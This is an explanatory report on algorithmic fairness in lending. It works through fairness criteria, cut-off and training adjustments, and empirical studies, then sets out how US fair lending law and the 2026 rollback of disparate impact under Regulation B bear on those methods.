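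Fang and colleagues tested this on 9,195 American mortgages from 2018. Women and men had almost the same repayment rate (93.1% and 93.2%) and average credit score (743 and 744), but women's average income was about $88,000, compared with $131,000 for men. Models trained to satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds or equal repayment rates among approved loans left refused women further from approval than refused men. Penalizing unequal effort during training cut this gap by up to about 60%, with little loss of accuracy. The version with knock-on effects cut it by more than 90%, but predicted less well and increased expected losses.

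The method also produces advice for individuals. The model rejected one borrower with a credit score of 662 and an income of $92,000. The easiest plan for getting approved was to raise the score by 13 points, earn about $25,000 more, borrow $1,740 less, slightly reduce the debt-to-income ratio, and find a co-borrower. Whether that plan counts as the easiest depends entirely on the weights given to each change.

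The evidence for the gap between women and men is fairly weak. The data included only mortgages that lenders had granted, so the "refused" applicants are borrowers whom the model would have turned down. The measured gap also varied a lot across the five runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest distance between women's and men's cumulative effort distributions averaged 0.125, with a standard deviation of 0.093.

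A lender can also meet effort parity without meeting equal opportunity, or the reverse. In the running example, effort can be measured as the distance from a score of 80%. Refused applicants fall short by either 20 or 50 points, and in both groups twice as many fall short by 50 as by 20. The average shortfall is therefore 40 points in both A and B, which meets effort parity, but the true positive rates differ by 20 points, which violates equal opportunity.

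Averaging over refused applicants also creates a loophole, because a lender can lower a group's average effort by refusing more people who only just miss the cut-off. Fang and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in their experiment, where the penalty seems to have made the model stricter with marginal applicants. They don't treat an effort gap as proof of unfairness, since one group may be further from approval for reasons related to repayment. They recommend using the gap as a diagnostic alongside measures of risk.

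### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence would narrow many of these disputes. Lenders could find out how a default affects a borrower's later credit and income, how much a successful first loan helps, and whether rent records or similar data would identify good borrowers at a reasonable cost. Another factual question, though a hard one, is whether a group's low true positive rate comes from poor data, a biased record of repayment or a real difference in risk. Critics and defenders of demographic parity could change their minds about a particular loan product if the extra borrowers approved under it repaid far more or less often than expected.

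Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Lowering B's cut-off to 60% gives 120 more people loans that they repay and 80 more people loans that they don't. Someone who thinks a default harms a borrower more than one and a half times as much as a repaid loan helps should oppose the change, at least for B's sake. Credit scores provide one way to compare the harm with the benefit, but they can't determine how to weigh one family's first home against another family's bankruptcy.

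It is also a matter of values whether a lender should bear the cost of inequality it didn't cause, and whether refusing good applicants in one group can ever be an acceptable way to achieve equality with another. The moral weight of the coin example is a question of values too, since people who agree about how an algorithm works still disagree about whether someone it misclassifies has a claim against the lender or has only been unlucky. Kozodoi and colleagues want a democratic debate to decide which criterion lenders should follow, which seems more appropriate for these questions than leaving the choice to each lender's modelling team.

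## Changing the model or the cut-offs to close the gap

A lender can narrow a gap in true positive rates in several ways, and it will probably start with the few that make money. It can look for better information about applicants, then search among models that perform equally well, then train a model with a penalty on the gap, and finally set a separate cut-off for each group.

The profit figures so far assume that a default loses 4 times what a repaid loan earns. The cost of closing a gap depends heavily on that ratio, so the figures below also cover a ratio of 3. The break-even rate then falls from 80% to 75%. The lender still approves only the 90% band, but its profit rises from 520 to 624.

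### Better information

Suppose the lender finds a new variable that splits group B's 60% band into 100 applicants who repay 90% of the time and 100 who repay 30% of the time. It approves the first 100 and still refuses the rest. This brings its approvals to 450 of the 600 applicants in B who would repay, so B's true positive rate rises from 60% to 75%. The default rate among B's approved loans stays at 10%, and the scores are still calibrated. Profit rises from 520 to 570, or from 624 to 684 if each default loses 3.

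The new variable is therefore worth 50 to a lender that cares only about profit. As before, better data on B are worth more to a lender committed to equal true positive rates, which would earn 550 with the variable and 440 without it, a difference of 110.

Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting a lender's decisions only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option. That order seems right, but more information doesn't always help. As an earlier example showed, a variable that splits B's 90% band can lower B's true positive rate while raising profit.

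### Searching among equally good models

A lender that can't get new data may still be able to use its existing data differently. Suppose it has two candidate models, each slightly better than the present one. One splits A's 60% band into 60 people who repay 90% of the time and 60 who repay 30% of the time. The other does the same for 120 of the 200 people in B's 60% band. Either model lets the lender approve 60 more people, of whom 54 repay, raising profit to 550.

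| Model | Profit | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts A's 60% band | 550 | 87.5% | 60% | 27.5 points |
| Sorts part of B's 60% band | 550 | 80% | 69% | 11 points |

A lender that looks only at profit or accuracy has no reason to prefer either of two models that perform equally well on that measure, even if one has a smaller disparity. Computer scientists call the existence of such alternatives model multiplicity. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a model with a given error rate can distribute its errors over the population in many ways. Unless a model is already as accurate as the data allow, other models with similar accuracy make different mistakes. Some of those models will probably have a smaller disparity, unless the lender already has the one with the smallest.

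Developers can find these models by searching widely, as a few lenders already do, and by varying steps such as how they fill in missing values. Black, Koepke and colleagues accept that this doesn't guarantee a large improvement. An accurate model has few errors to redistribute, nobody knows in advance which changes will help most, and the search uses staff and computing time. A strict definition of "equally good" also leaves fewer models to choose from.

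### How far a search can go

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines two excuses a lender might give for not finding a better model. It measures disparity by approval rates, as most of this literature does.

One excuse is that equal approval rates always cost accuracy. If the groups have different base rates, a perfect predictor does have unequal approval rates, so there is a conflict at the very top. Laufer and colleagues work out where it starts. They define a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ reflects the cost of bad loans. Some set of decisions is at least as useful and has equal approval rates whenever the present model's usefulness is no more than

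1 − min(n₁ / n₊, λ × n₂ / n₋) × (difference in base rates)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower base rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers of would-be repayers and would-be defaulters. In the running example, λ is 2.06 and the limit is 0.909. A lender with perfect foresight would earn a profit of 1,320. It could equalize approval rates by turning away 120 of A's repayers, which would reduce its profit to 1,200. The actual lender earns 520, well below the level at which the conflict becomes unavoidable.

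This is a weaker result than it sounds. It shows that a suitable set of decisions exists, but the lender might need to know who will repay in order to find it. With only the three scores in the example, any move towards equal approval rates costs money. The theorem defeats the claim that improvement is mathematically impossible, and a lender could still argue that its data don't allow it. (Equal opportunity has no such limit even in theory, since a perfect predictor satisfies it.)

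The other excuse is that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding a model with a smaller disparity and no loss of usefulness is NP-hard in general, by relating it to the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact total. But they also show that a lender can efficiently get as close as it likes to the smallest possible disparity, which is enough if an alternative counts only when it is noticeably better. The proof assumes that the lender knows the true repayment probability and the group mix for every type of applicant, which no real lender does.

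### Why gains can vanish on new data

A lender that compares many models is likely to overestimate the improvement. Suppose it trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 20 points. In a sample the size of the running example, the standard error of each measured gap is about 2.5 points. If the errors were independent, the smallest of the 100 measured gaps would average about 14 points, and the lender would report a six-point improvement that didn't exist. Testing all the models on the same applicants makes their errors similar, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The lender can avoid the problem by choosing the model on one set of data and measuring its gap on another.

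Laufer and colleagues did this with 1,000 German loans and with census data used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They generated 10,000 versions of each type of model by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They then repeatedly drew up to 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap in approval rates on one set of data, and measured its gap again on a fresh set.

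The improvement persisted on the census data. The chosen model's gap was smaller than the average for the models drawn, by 4.5 points for decision trees, 1.7 points for logistic regression and 0.6 to 1 point for random forests, which combine many trees. The random forests also became slightly more useful, and the logistic regression slightly less useful.

On the German loans, none of the improvements was statistically significant. The model the search picked turned out to have the smallest gap in 0.4% to 1.75% of trials, compared with 1% for a random choice among 100 models. The sample was small and the gap was tiny to begin with, so there was little improvement to find. Even on the census data, the search missed the best random forest about two-thirds of the time. A lender acting in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer, and Laufer and colleagues warn against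 punishing the lender for that.

The same problem makes it hard to define a less discriminatory model. Someone challenging a lender could propose a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the lender's old data and everyone in its recent data. This rule would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the recent data, but it would be useless for the next applicant. Both sides have already seen all the data, so none remain for testing the proposal. Laufer and colleagues conclude that measured performance can't establish whether a model qualifies as a less discriminatory alternative. Their definition requires an alternative that one can "reasonably" expect to be as accurate in future with a significantly smaller disparity, which leaves room for judgement about whether a complicated model has just memorized its data.

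### Training with a penalty on the gap

A lender can train a model to have a small gap, instead of generating many models and hoping that one does. The training procedure adds a penalty for the gap to the usual measure of error, and a number λ, unrelated to the λ above, sets the penalty's strength. Most training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, but a gap in true positive rates changes in jumps as individual people cross the cut-off. Developers therefore replace both the error and the gap with smooth approximations.

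A model that minimizes the approximations might not minimize the real thing. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, work out which pairs of approximations lead to the same decisions as the exact objective, given unlimited data. They also give the form of the best decision rule. If the model may use group membership, and repayment is the positive outcome, the penalty amounts to a separate cut-off for each group:

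- for A, t / (1 − λ(1 − s) / π)
- for B, t / (1 + λs / π)

where t is the break-even rate, π is the overall base rate and s is A's share of all would-be repayers. In the example, these are 0.8, 0.66 and 0.545. When λ is 0.1, the cut-offs are 86% for A and 74% for B, and no decision changes. When λ is 0.2, they are 93% and 69%, so the lender refuses everyone in A while still approving 60% of B's repayers. A 20-point gap in A's favour has become a 60-point gap in B's. The example exaggerates the problem because it has only three scores, but it shows why a lender has to tune the penalty carefully. This kind of penalty goes on rewarding the model after the gap has closed.

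If the model can't use group membership when making decisions, the rule uses the probability that a repayer with the same file belongs to A instead. The model then gives higher scores to anyone whose file looks typical of B, including some people in A. Whether or not the model uses group membership, its output is no longer a repayment probability, so a lender that also sets interest rates by risk would need to keep a separate, calibrated score.

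Song and colleagues tested the method on 150,000 American credit records, comparing people under 25 with everyone else. The model used age in training but not in its predictions. The gap was 12.7 points without a penalty. Setting λ to 0.9 reduced it to 0.15 points and hardly changed the average cost of the model's mistakes, which went from 0.0401 to 0.0399. Setting λ to 2 widened the gap to 48.9 points. A logistic regression produced a similar pattern, with its smallest gap, about half a point, when λ was 0.4.

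The study codes serious delinquency as the positive outcome, so in the terms used here it closed a gap in false positive rates, with almost no trade-off, but did not establish equal opportunity. Young people who would repay could still be refused loans more often than older people who would repay.

The near-zero gap is also uncertain. Only about 217 of the young people in the data defaulted, so the margin of error is roughly six points either way, and Song and colleagues chose the best penalty using the same results they report. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty can greatly reduce a gap with little loss of performance, but weaker evidence that it can eliminate one.

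### Separate cut-offs for each group

If the gap remains, the lender can keep the model and change the cut-offs, which leaves a calibrated score calibrated. But the lender then needs to know each applicant's group when it decides, which may be unlawful. The table shows the effect of each option in the running example, without the new variable.

| Policy | True positive rate (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | Profit if a default loses 4 | Profit if a default loses 3 |
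|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% cut-off for both | 80% / 60% | 22.9% / 10% | 520 | 624 |
| 60% cut-off for both | 90% / 80% | 40% / 30% | 200 | 432 |
| 90% for A, 60% for B | 80% / 80% | 22.9% / 30% | 320 | 504 |
| 90% for both, but refuse a random quarter of A's 90% band | 60% / 60% | 17.1% / 10% | 440 | 528 |
| Equalized odds, using lotteries | 70% / 70% | 20% / 20% | 380 | 516 |

Lowering the shared cut-off is the worst of these policies for profit, and it closes only half of the gap. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, nevertheless use a single cut-off because they consider separate ones unlawful in areas such as lending. They choose the cut-off that minimizes a weighted sum of the two kinds of error and the gap in true positive rates, subject to a fixed limit on how many people the system can select. In over 80% of the configurations they tested, the limit determined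 the cut-off and the weight on fairness made no difference. Their systems select high-risk people for attention, but a lender short of funds faces a similar limit. If the example's lender had money for only 1,200 loans, it couldn't move to a shared cut-off of 60%, which requires 1,360.

### Moving along the ROC curve

Hardt and colleagues give a general method for choosing separate cut-offs. For each group, the lender plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. This gives the group's ROC curve, which runs from 0% on both axes, where the lender refuses everyone, to 100% on both, where it approves everyone. In the example, A's curve passes through a false positive rate of 22.9% with a true positive rate of 80%, then 40% with 90%. B's curve passes through 10% with 60%, then 30% with 80%.

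Equal opportunity requires the two groups to be at the same height on their curves. The lender tries different heights and keeps the most profitable. In the example, lowering A's true positive rate by one point costs 4, because the lender refuses eight people who would have earned it 0.5 each on average. Raising B's by one point costs 10, because the lender approves ten people who each lose it 1. The most profitable shared rate is therefore 60%, and the method closes the gap by refusing good applicants in A. The result is the same if a default loses 3, which makes the two costs 4.8 and 6. A lender that wants to help B has to rule this out, for example by fixing A's cut-off at 90%.

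The lender has to refuse a random quarter of a band only because the example has so few distinct scores. When scores vary continuously, every height on the curve corresponds to an exact cut-off, so the lender can satisfy equal opportunity without refusing anyone at random.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both groups must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, which puts them at the same point on a ROC plot. The groups' ROC curves may meet only at the ends, where the lender refuses everyone or approves everyone. If they also cross elsewhere, lending at that point may be unprofitable. The lender has more options if it assigns applicants at random to one of two cut-offs. It can then reach any point on the straight line between two points of a curve, and so any point below the curve that is still better than guessing. In practice, it approves everyone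 above an upper cut-off, refuses everyone below a lower one, and draws lots for those in between.

In the example, the best shared point has a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 70%. To reach it, the lender approves a random seven-eighths of group A's 90% band. In group B, it approves everyone in the 90% band and a random half of the 60% band. Some people in the same group with the same score then get different answers by chance, which the lender may find hard to explain to them.

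The method needs no retraining, only the score, the group and the overall error rates. It also works well with a slightly imperfect score. If the worst mistake counts as a loss of 1, using an imperfect score increases the loss by at most 2√2 times that score's distance from the best possible one. This distance is the largest difference between the two scores' true positive rates or false positive rates within any group, at any cut-off.

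But calculating the error rates requires an estimate of how many refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose the lender lowers B's cut-off to 60% and only half of the people in that band repay. The extra loans then lose 300 instead of 200, but a lender that checked only the gap would hardly notice, because B's true positive rate is 79.3% and the groups are still almost equal.

### The FICO case study

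Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which they treated as FICO scores, for Asian, white, Hispanic and black people. They compared each policy with the most profitable one, which sets a separate cut-off for each racial group at the score where 82% of that group's members don't default.

As the earlier table showed, a single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The single cut-off fell slightly short of the maximum because the same score means slightly different risks in different groups. Among people who wouldn't default, black people were much less likely to qualify under the single cut-off than white or Asian people. Equal opportunity removed that difference. Under demographic parity, black people who wouldn't default were more likely to qualify than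 others who wouldn't.

Equalized odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy, while equalized odds requires it to treat every group's scores as no more informative than those of the group hardest to predict. Equalized odds also made lending more cautious, so people in every group who wouldn't default found it slightly harder to get a loan.

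The ranking of the policies can change with the amount lost on a default. In the running example, the cheapest way to achieve demographic parity is to refuse 240 people in A's 90% band. If a default loses 4, this leaves a profit of 400, slightly more than under equalized odds. If a default loses 3, it leaves 480, compared with 516 under equalized odds.

The percentages are also a poor guide to what equal opportunity would cost a lender today. The scores are more than twenty years old, and the outcome is default on any account. Hardt and colleagues chose that outcome partly because it shows the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity more clearly. Default on a particular new loan was much rarer, so a real lender with an 82% break-even rate could lend to people with scores far below 620, where the study's lender breaks even. The study's lender also uses only the score, whereas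 real lenders may look at income and existing debts, and can charge riskier borrowers more. The calculation treats the error rates as known exactly, so it can't show how well the chosen cut-offs would work on new applicants.

### What eight methods cost on seven data sets

Kozodoi and colleagues tested such methods on new data. They used seven sets of credit records, ranging from 1,000 to 307,511 people, and compared borrowers under 25 with older ones. They used 60% of each data set to train ordinary models and fit eight kinds of fairness adjustment, then measured profit and fairness on the remaining 40%. The error-rate gap in the table is the average of the differences between the two age groups in true and false positive rates. Both columns show the average change from an ordinary model.

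| Method | How it works | Profit | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Resamples the training data so that age and repayment look unrelated | −23.0% | −61% |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters the inputs so that they don't reveal age | −10.6% | −5% |
| Prejudice remover | Penalizes a link between age and predictions in training | −4.3% | −9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains the model to stop a second model from guessing age | −13.9% | −3% |
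| Meta fair algorithm | Trains under a limit on group differences | −7.3% | +21% |
| Reject option classification | Approves younger and refuses older applicants among borderline cases | −30.7% | −75% |
| Equalized odds adjustment | Applies Hardt and colleagues' method | −59.7% | +11% |
| Platt scaling by group | Recalibrates scores separately for each age group | −27.0% | +108% |

The methods reduced profit by 22% on average. Reject option classification narrowed the gap most, but cut profit by nearly a third. The prejudice remover reduced profit the least but did little to narrow the gap. Calibrating each group separately more than doubled the error-rate gap, which is consistent with the conflict between the two criteria. Profit also fell, which is surprising because accurate probabilities ought to help a lender.

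The equalized odds adjustment earned the least profit and left the gap wider than before. In the FICO study, the same approach cost only about a fifth of profit and closed the gap completely. One likely reason for the difference is that Hardt and colleagues calculated the results on the same data they used to set the cut-offs, whereas Kozodoi and colleagues estimated the cut-offs from a limited number of young borrowers and applied them to other people. In the smallest data set, only about 190 of the 1,000 borrowers were under 25. This is probably the strongest practical reason to test the method on held-out data before relying on it.

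Kozodoi and colleagues then looked for the best trade-offs achieved by any method. Getting the error-rate gap below 0.2 cost 4.9% of profit on average, while eliminating it cost more than 35%. They conclude that a lender can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost.

The conclusion depends on 0.2 being a reasonable level. The running example's original policy, which refuses 40% of B's repayers and 20% of A's, has a gap of 0.164 on this measure and would already pass. The measure can also be zero when the error rates differ, because a higher true positive rate in one group can cancel out a higher false positive rate in the other. Kozodoi and colleagues picked the best trade-offs from the test results, so a lender that had to choose a method in advance would probably do worse.

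The results may not carry over to race or sex either. People under 25 made up 2% to 20% of each data set, and a larger group would give a lender more data for setting its cut-offs. All the records include a repayment outcome, so they leave out refused applicants, whom equal opportunity is mainly meant to protect.

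## What United States law requires and forbids

If the groups in the running example are races or sexes, US law almost certainly forbids giving group B a lower cut-off, which was the surest way to close the gap. The law also doesn't require lenders to meet the equal opportunity criterion. People have long been able to challenge a lender whose neutral policies produce unequal approval rates. But federal agencies have been abandoning such claims since 2025, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the main lending statute allows them.

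### Two statutes and two kinds of discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers every kind of credit. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin and age. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance and people who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. The ban on discrimination applies to "any aspect of a credit transaction", so unlike equal opportunity it covers interest rates and loan amounts as well as approvals. Regulation B contains ECOA's detailed rules, including limits on what lenders may ask about race.

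The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in home loans based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin or family status, but not age. Mortgage lenders must follow both this Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), while car lenders and credit card companies usually have to follow only ECOA.

Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic, as when a lender adds ten points to every man's score. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group without sufficient justification. A lender that refuses everyone earning less than $40,000 might be liable for disparate impact if the rule excludes more women than men and income is a poor predictor of repayment.

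### Separate cut-offs and race in the score

Suppose group B is women and the lender approves the 60% band only in B. A man and a woman apply with the same score in that band, and the lender refuses the man because he is a man. This is disparate treatment, and a good motive is unlikely to excuse it. ECOA protects "any applicant", so the man can sue just as a woman could if the cut-offs were reversed.

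The same objection applies to a lottery that affects only one group, such as refusing a random quarter of A's best applicants. ECOA also entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal, so the lender would have to tell these applicants that it had picked them at random from the men.

The ban on disparate treatment also keeps race and sex out of the score. The official commentary on Regulation B, reprinted in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lets a statistically sound scoring system use age, as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. The system may not use any other protected characteristic. The online lender that Coots and colleagues audited therefore couldn't correct its score by adding race and gender, even though adding them made the rebuilt model accurate for every group. The law prohibits the most direct way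 to achieve calibration, as well as the most direct way to achieve equal opportunity.

Lenders have more freedom with age. They could use an applicant's age to make scores accurate for people under 25, and the commentary also lets them favour elderly applicants. It gives no similar permission to favour young applicants, so a lower cut-off for people under 25 would be legally risky.

### What a disparate impact case measures

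Until July 2026, the commentary on Regulation B described a three-step test. A lender's practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. Courts use a similar test under the Fair Housing Act.

The first step resembles demographic parity, because the challenger usually compares approval rates. In the example, the lender approves 40% of B and 64% of A. The challenger also has to tie the gap to a particular policy, and a gap alone doesn't make the lender liable. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but warned against reading the statute in a way that led to racial quotas.

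This step can miss a violation of equal opportunity. The lender that chose its borrowers from B by lottery had equal approval rates, which would give a challenger nothing to complain about, although applicants who would repay were less likely to get a loan in B than in A. (Those in B could still sue for disparate treatment, since only B faced the lottery.)

The business defence is closer to calibration. Under the old commentary, a minimum income for an overdraft might exclude women and minority applicants at a higher rate than others, but it was probably lawful if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness. The lender in the running example has a good defence because loans in the 60% band would lose money on average in both groups.

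However, the defence requires less than calibration within groups. The commentary suggests that a lender might keep a scoring system valid by checking the delinquency rate in each score interval, but it doesn't mention checking each group separately. A lender could follow that advice and miss the errors that Coots and colleagues found.

The last step concerns less discriminatory alternatives. If a new variable sorted B's 60% band into good and bad risks, as in an earlier example, the lender could approve 50% of B instead of 40% and raise its profit from 520 to 570. A challenger who identified such a variable would have a strong case. A challenger who proposed separate cut-offs for each group would have a much weaker one, because the lender would commit disparate treatment by adopting them.

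### The legal standing of equal opportunity

Neither statute mentions the approval rate among people who would repay, nor does Regulation B. No reported decision appears to have adopted that rate as a legal test. The similarity between the names of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the equal opportunity criterion is a coincidence.

The legal idea closest to the equal opportunity criterion is the qualified applicant. Someone who alleges disparate treatment without direct evidence typically shows that they were qualified for the loan and that the lender refused them while approving similar people outside their group. In employment law, the Supreme Court in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) compared a workforce with the qualified people in the labour market rather than with the whole population.

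A legal comparison limited to qualified applicants differs from equal opportunity because courts judge qualification by what the lender could know when it decided, not by whether the applicant would repay. In the running example, everyone in the 60% band fails the lender's standard, including the 120 people in B who would have repaid. By the legal measure there is no gap, because the lender approves all the qualified applicants in both groups.

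A challenger could still use true positive rates as evidence, for example to argue that the lender ignored cheap data that would have identified good borrowers in group B. A court would treat the rates as support for a disparate impact claim, so they help the challenger only where the law allows such claims.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can direct which cases agencies pursue, but it can't amend a statute. The FDIC soon removed disparate impact from its examination manual. The Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025) reports that FDIC examiners now look only for disparate treatment, under both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act.

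The CFPB went further and changed the regulation. It proposed a rule in November 2025 and adopted it unchanged on 22 April 2026, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the regulator had never taken this position in the nearly fifty years since ECOA became law.

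Regulation B used to say that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply to lending, but it now says that ECOA doesn't provide for one. Under the new commentary, ECOA prohibits neutral criteria only if they act as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender designed or applied them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on those characteristics.

The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants to words and images that a lender knows, or should know, would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) gives examples of what the old ban prevented, including lenders avoiding black communities when they opened branches or advertised. A true positive rate can't reveal that kind of exclusion.

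The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, followed on 7 August 2026. It announced that it has no authority to bring disparate impact claims under ECOA or its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. It also loosened the obligations in three earlier settlements, but it will still pursue disparate treatment.

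Disparate impact law gives a lender a chance to justify a policy that affects groups differently. This weakens the FTC's objection that "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently", which is true and would be a strong argument against a law that required equal approval rates. The FTC's *Disparate Impact Policy Statement* also says that it doesn't bind the public or override state law.

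The retreat extends beyond lending to employment law, from which lenders took both the three-step test and the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring.

### The argument over ECOA's wording

The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA covers only disparate treatment because it lacks language about the consequences of an action. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the main employment discrimination statute in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and in later cases it looked for such language. The age discrimination statute forbids employers to "otherwise adversely affect" a worker because of age, and the Fair Housing Act forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because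 of race. ECOA forbids lenders only to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" the listed characteristics.

Critics reply that "on the basis of" can describe a result. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) gives the example of someone who separates a banana from an orange by shape and so also separates them by colour. The example shows that sorting by one characteristic can unintentionally sort by another. It doesn't show that people ordinarily call this separating fruit "on the basis of" colour, and many would say the basis was shape.

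The critics have a better argument from another part of the Fair Housing Act, section 805, which covers home loans. It also forbids companies to "discriminate" and has no phrase about effects, yet the Supreme Court read it in *Inclusive Communities* to allow disparate impact claims. The CFPB answers that the Court explained this reading briefly, and that section 805 contains other evidence that it covers disparate impact. For example, it exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, and this exemption would be pointless if only disparate treatment were unlawful. ECOA's exemptions instead allow things that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a score.

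This distinction is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the appraiser exemption. The CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after the ban.

The two sides also disagree about a clause on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional. Critics say this implies that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB says it may refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness. Neither reading settles whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. ECOA also imposes duties that a lender can breach by accident, such as sending refusal notices, so the clause would have a purpose even without those claims.

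The legislative history supports the critics. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB replies that a statute's wording matters most, so a committee report can't supply the language about effects that ECOA lacks. Commenters who supported the rule added that the key words date from 1974, two years before the Senate report. By the CFPB's count, only two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows disparate impact claims, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding the question. Commenters pointed out that no court had ruled the other way.

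Finally, the CFPB argues that fear of liability pushes lenders to balance their decisions by race, which raises constitutional problems. Critics answer that the CFPB gave no examples, and that lending isn't a competition for a fixed number of places. The running example partly supports both sides. If the lender responds by making more loans in group B, nobody in group A loses one, but the lender's cheapest way to equalize true positive rates was to refuse good applicants in group A.

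### Why the rule doesn't settle the question

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. The CFPB acknowledges that courts have the final say on whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the new rule. Applicants can sue on their own, and a future administration could reverse the rule.

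ECOA protects a lender that acts in good faith in conformity with an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that stopped testing its model in July 2026 could try to use this defence, but a court would have to decide whether running an untested model counts as conforming to a rule that only states that the effects test doesn't apply.

The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, as LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) emphasizes, so mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under *Inclusive Communities*. Private groups and states may increasingly have to bring those claims, because Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* lists the federal housing department and the Department of Justice among the agencies rejecting or stepping back from disparate impact.

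Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy and two firms that test lending models, BLDS and SolasAI, filed one in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. They argue in their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts. They also claim that the CFPB acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers and skipped required procedures. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they further claim that the rule is invalid because of how Russell Vought became the CFPB's acting director.

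The two firms joined the lawsuit because they expect to lose business. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that banks will no longer have a legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias. This slightly overstates the change, because lenders ran such tests largely for fear of liability, which remains for mortgages and under some state laws. Nobody knows how much testing will stop. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the CFPB expected compliance costs to fall but lacked the data to estimate by how much.

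The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the other suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. It challenges all three parts of the rule, which Rouzer lists as the end of disparate impact, the narrower ban on discouragement and the limits on special purpose credit programs. A victory in either case might not settle whether ECOA covers disparate impact, because a judge could set the rule aside for a procedural fault or an invalid appointment without deciding that question.

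### Special purpose credit programs

An exception in ECOA once let lenders apply different standards to different groups. A company may run a special purpose credit program "to meet special social needs" if it follows the regulator's standards. Until July 2026, a bank could limit such a program to people of one race or sex. The bank needed a written plan, and the program had to serve people who would otherwise probably be denied credit or get it on worse terms than normal. In the running example, a bank might have used such a program to lend to applicants in B's 60% band.

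The new rule bars companies from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a special purpose credit program. They may still use religion, marital status, age or public assistance income, but only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise be refused credit because of that characteristic. Consumer groups objected that a lender could provide this evidence only by admitting that it would break the law without the program. The objection seems right for most lenders, since ECOA forbids refusing someone credit because of their religion. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* says the rule practically eliminates for-profit programs for groups that lenders have historically underserved.

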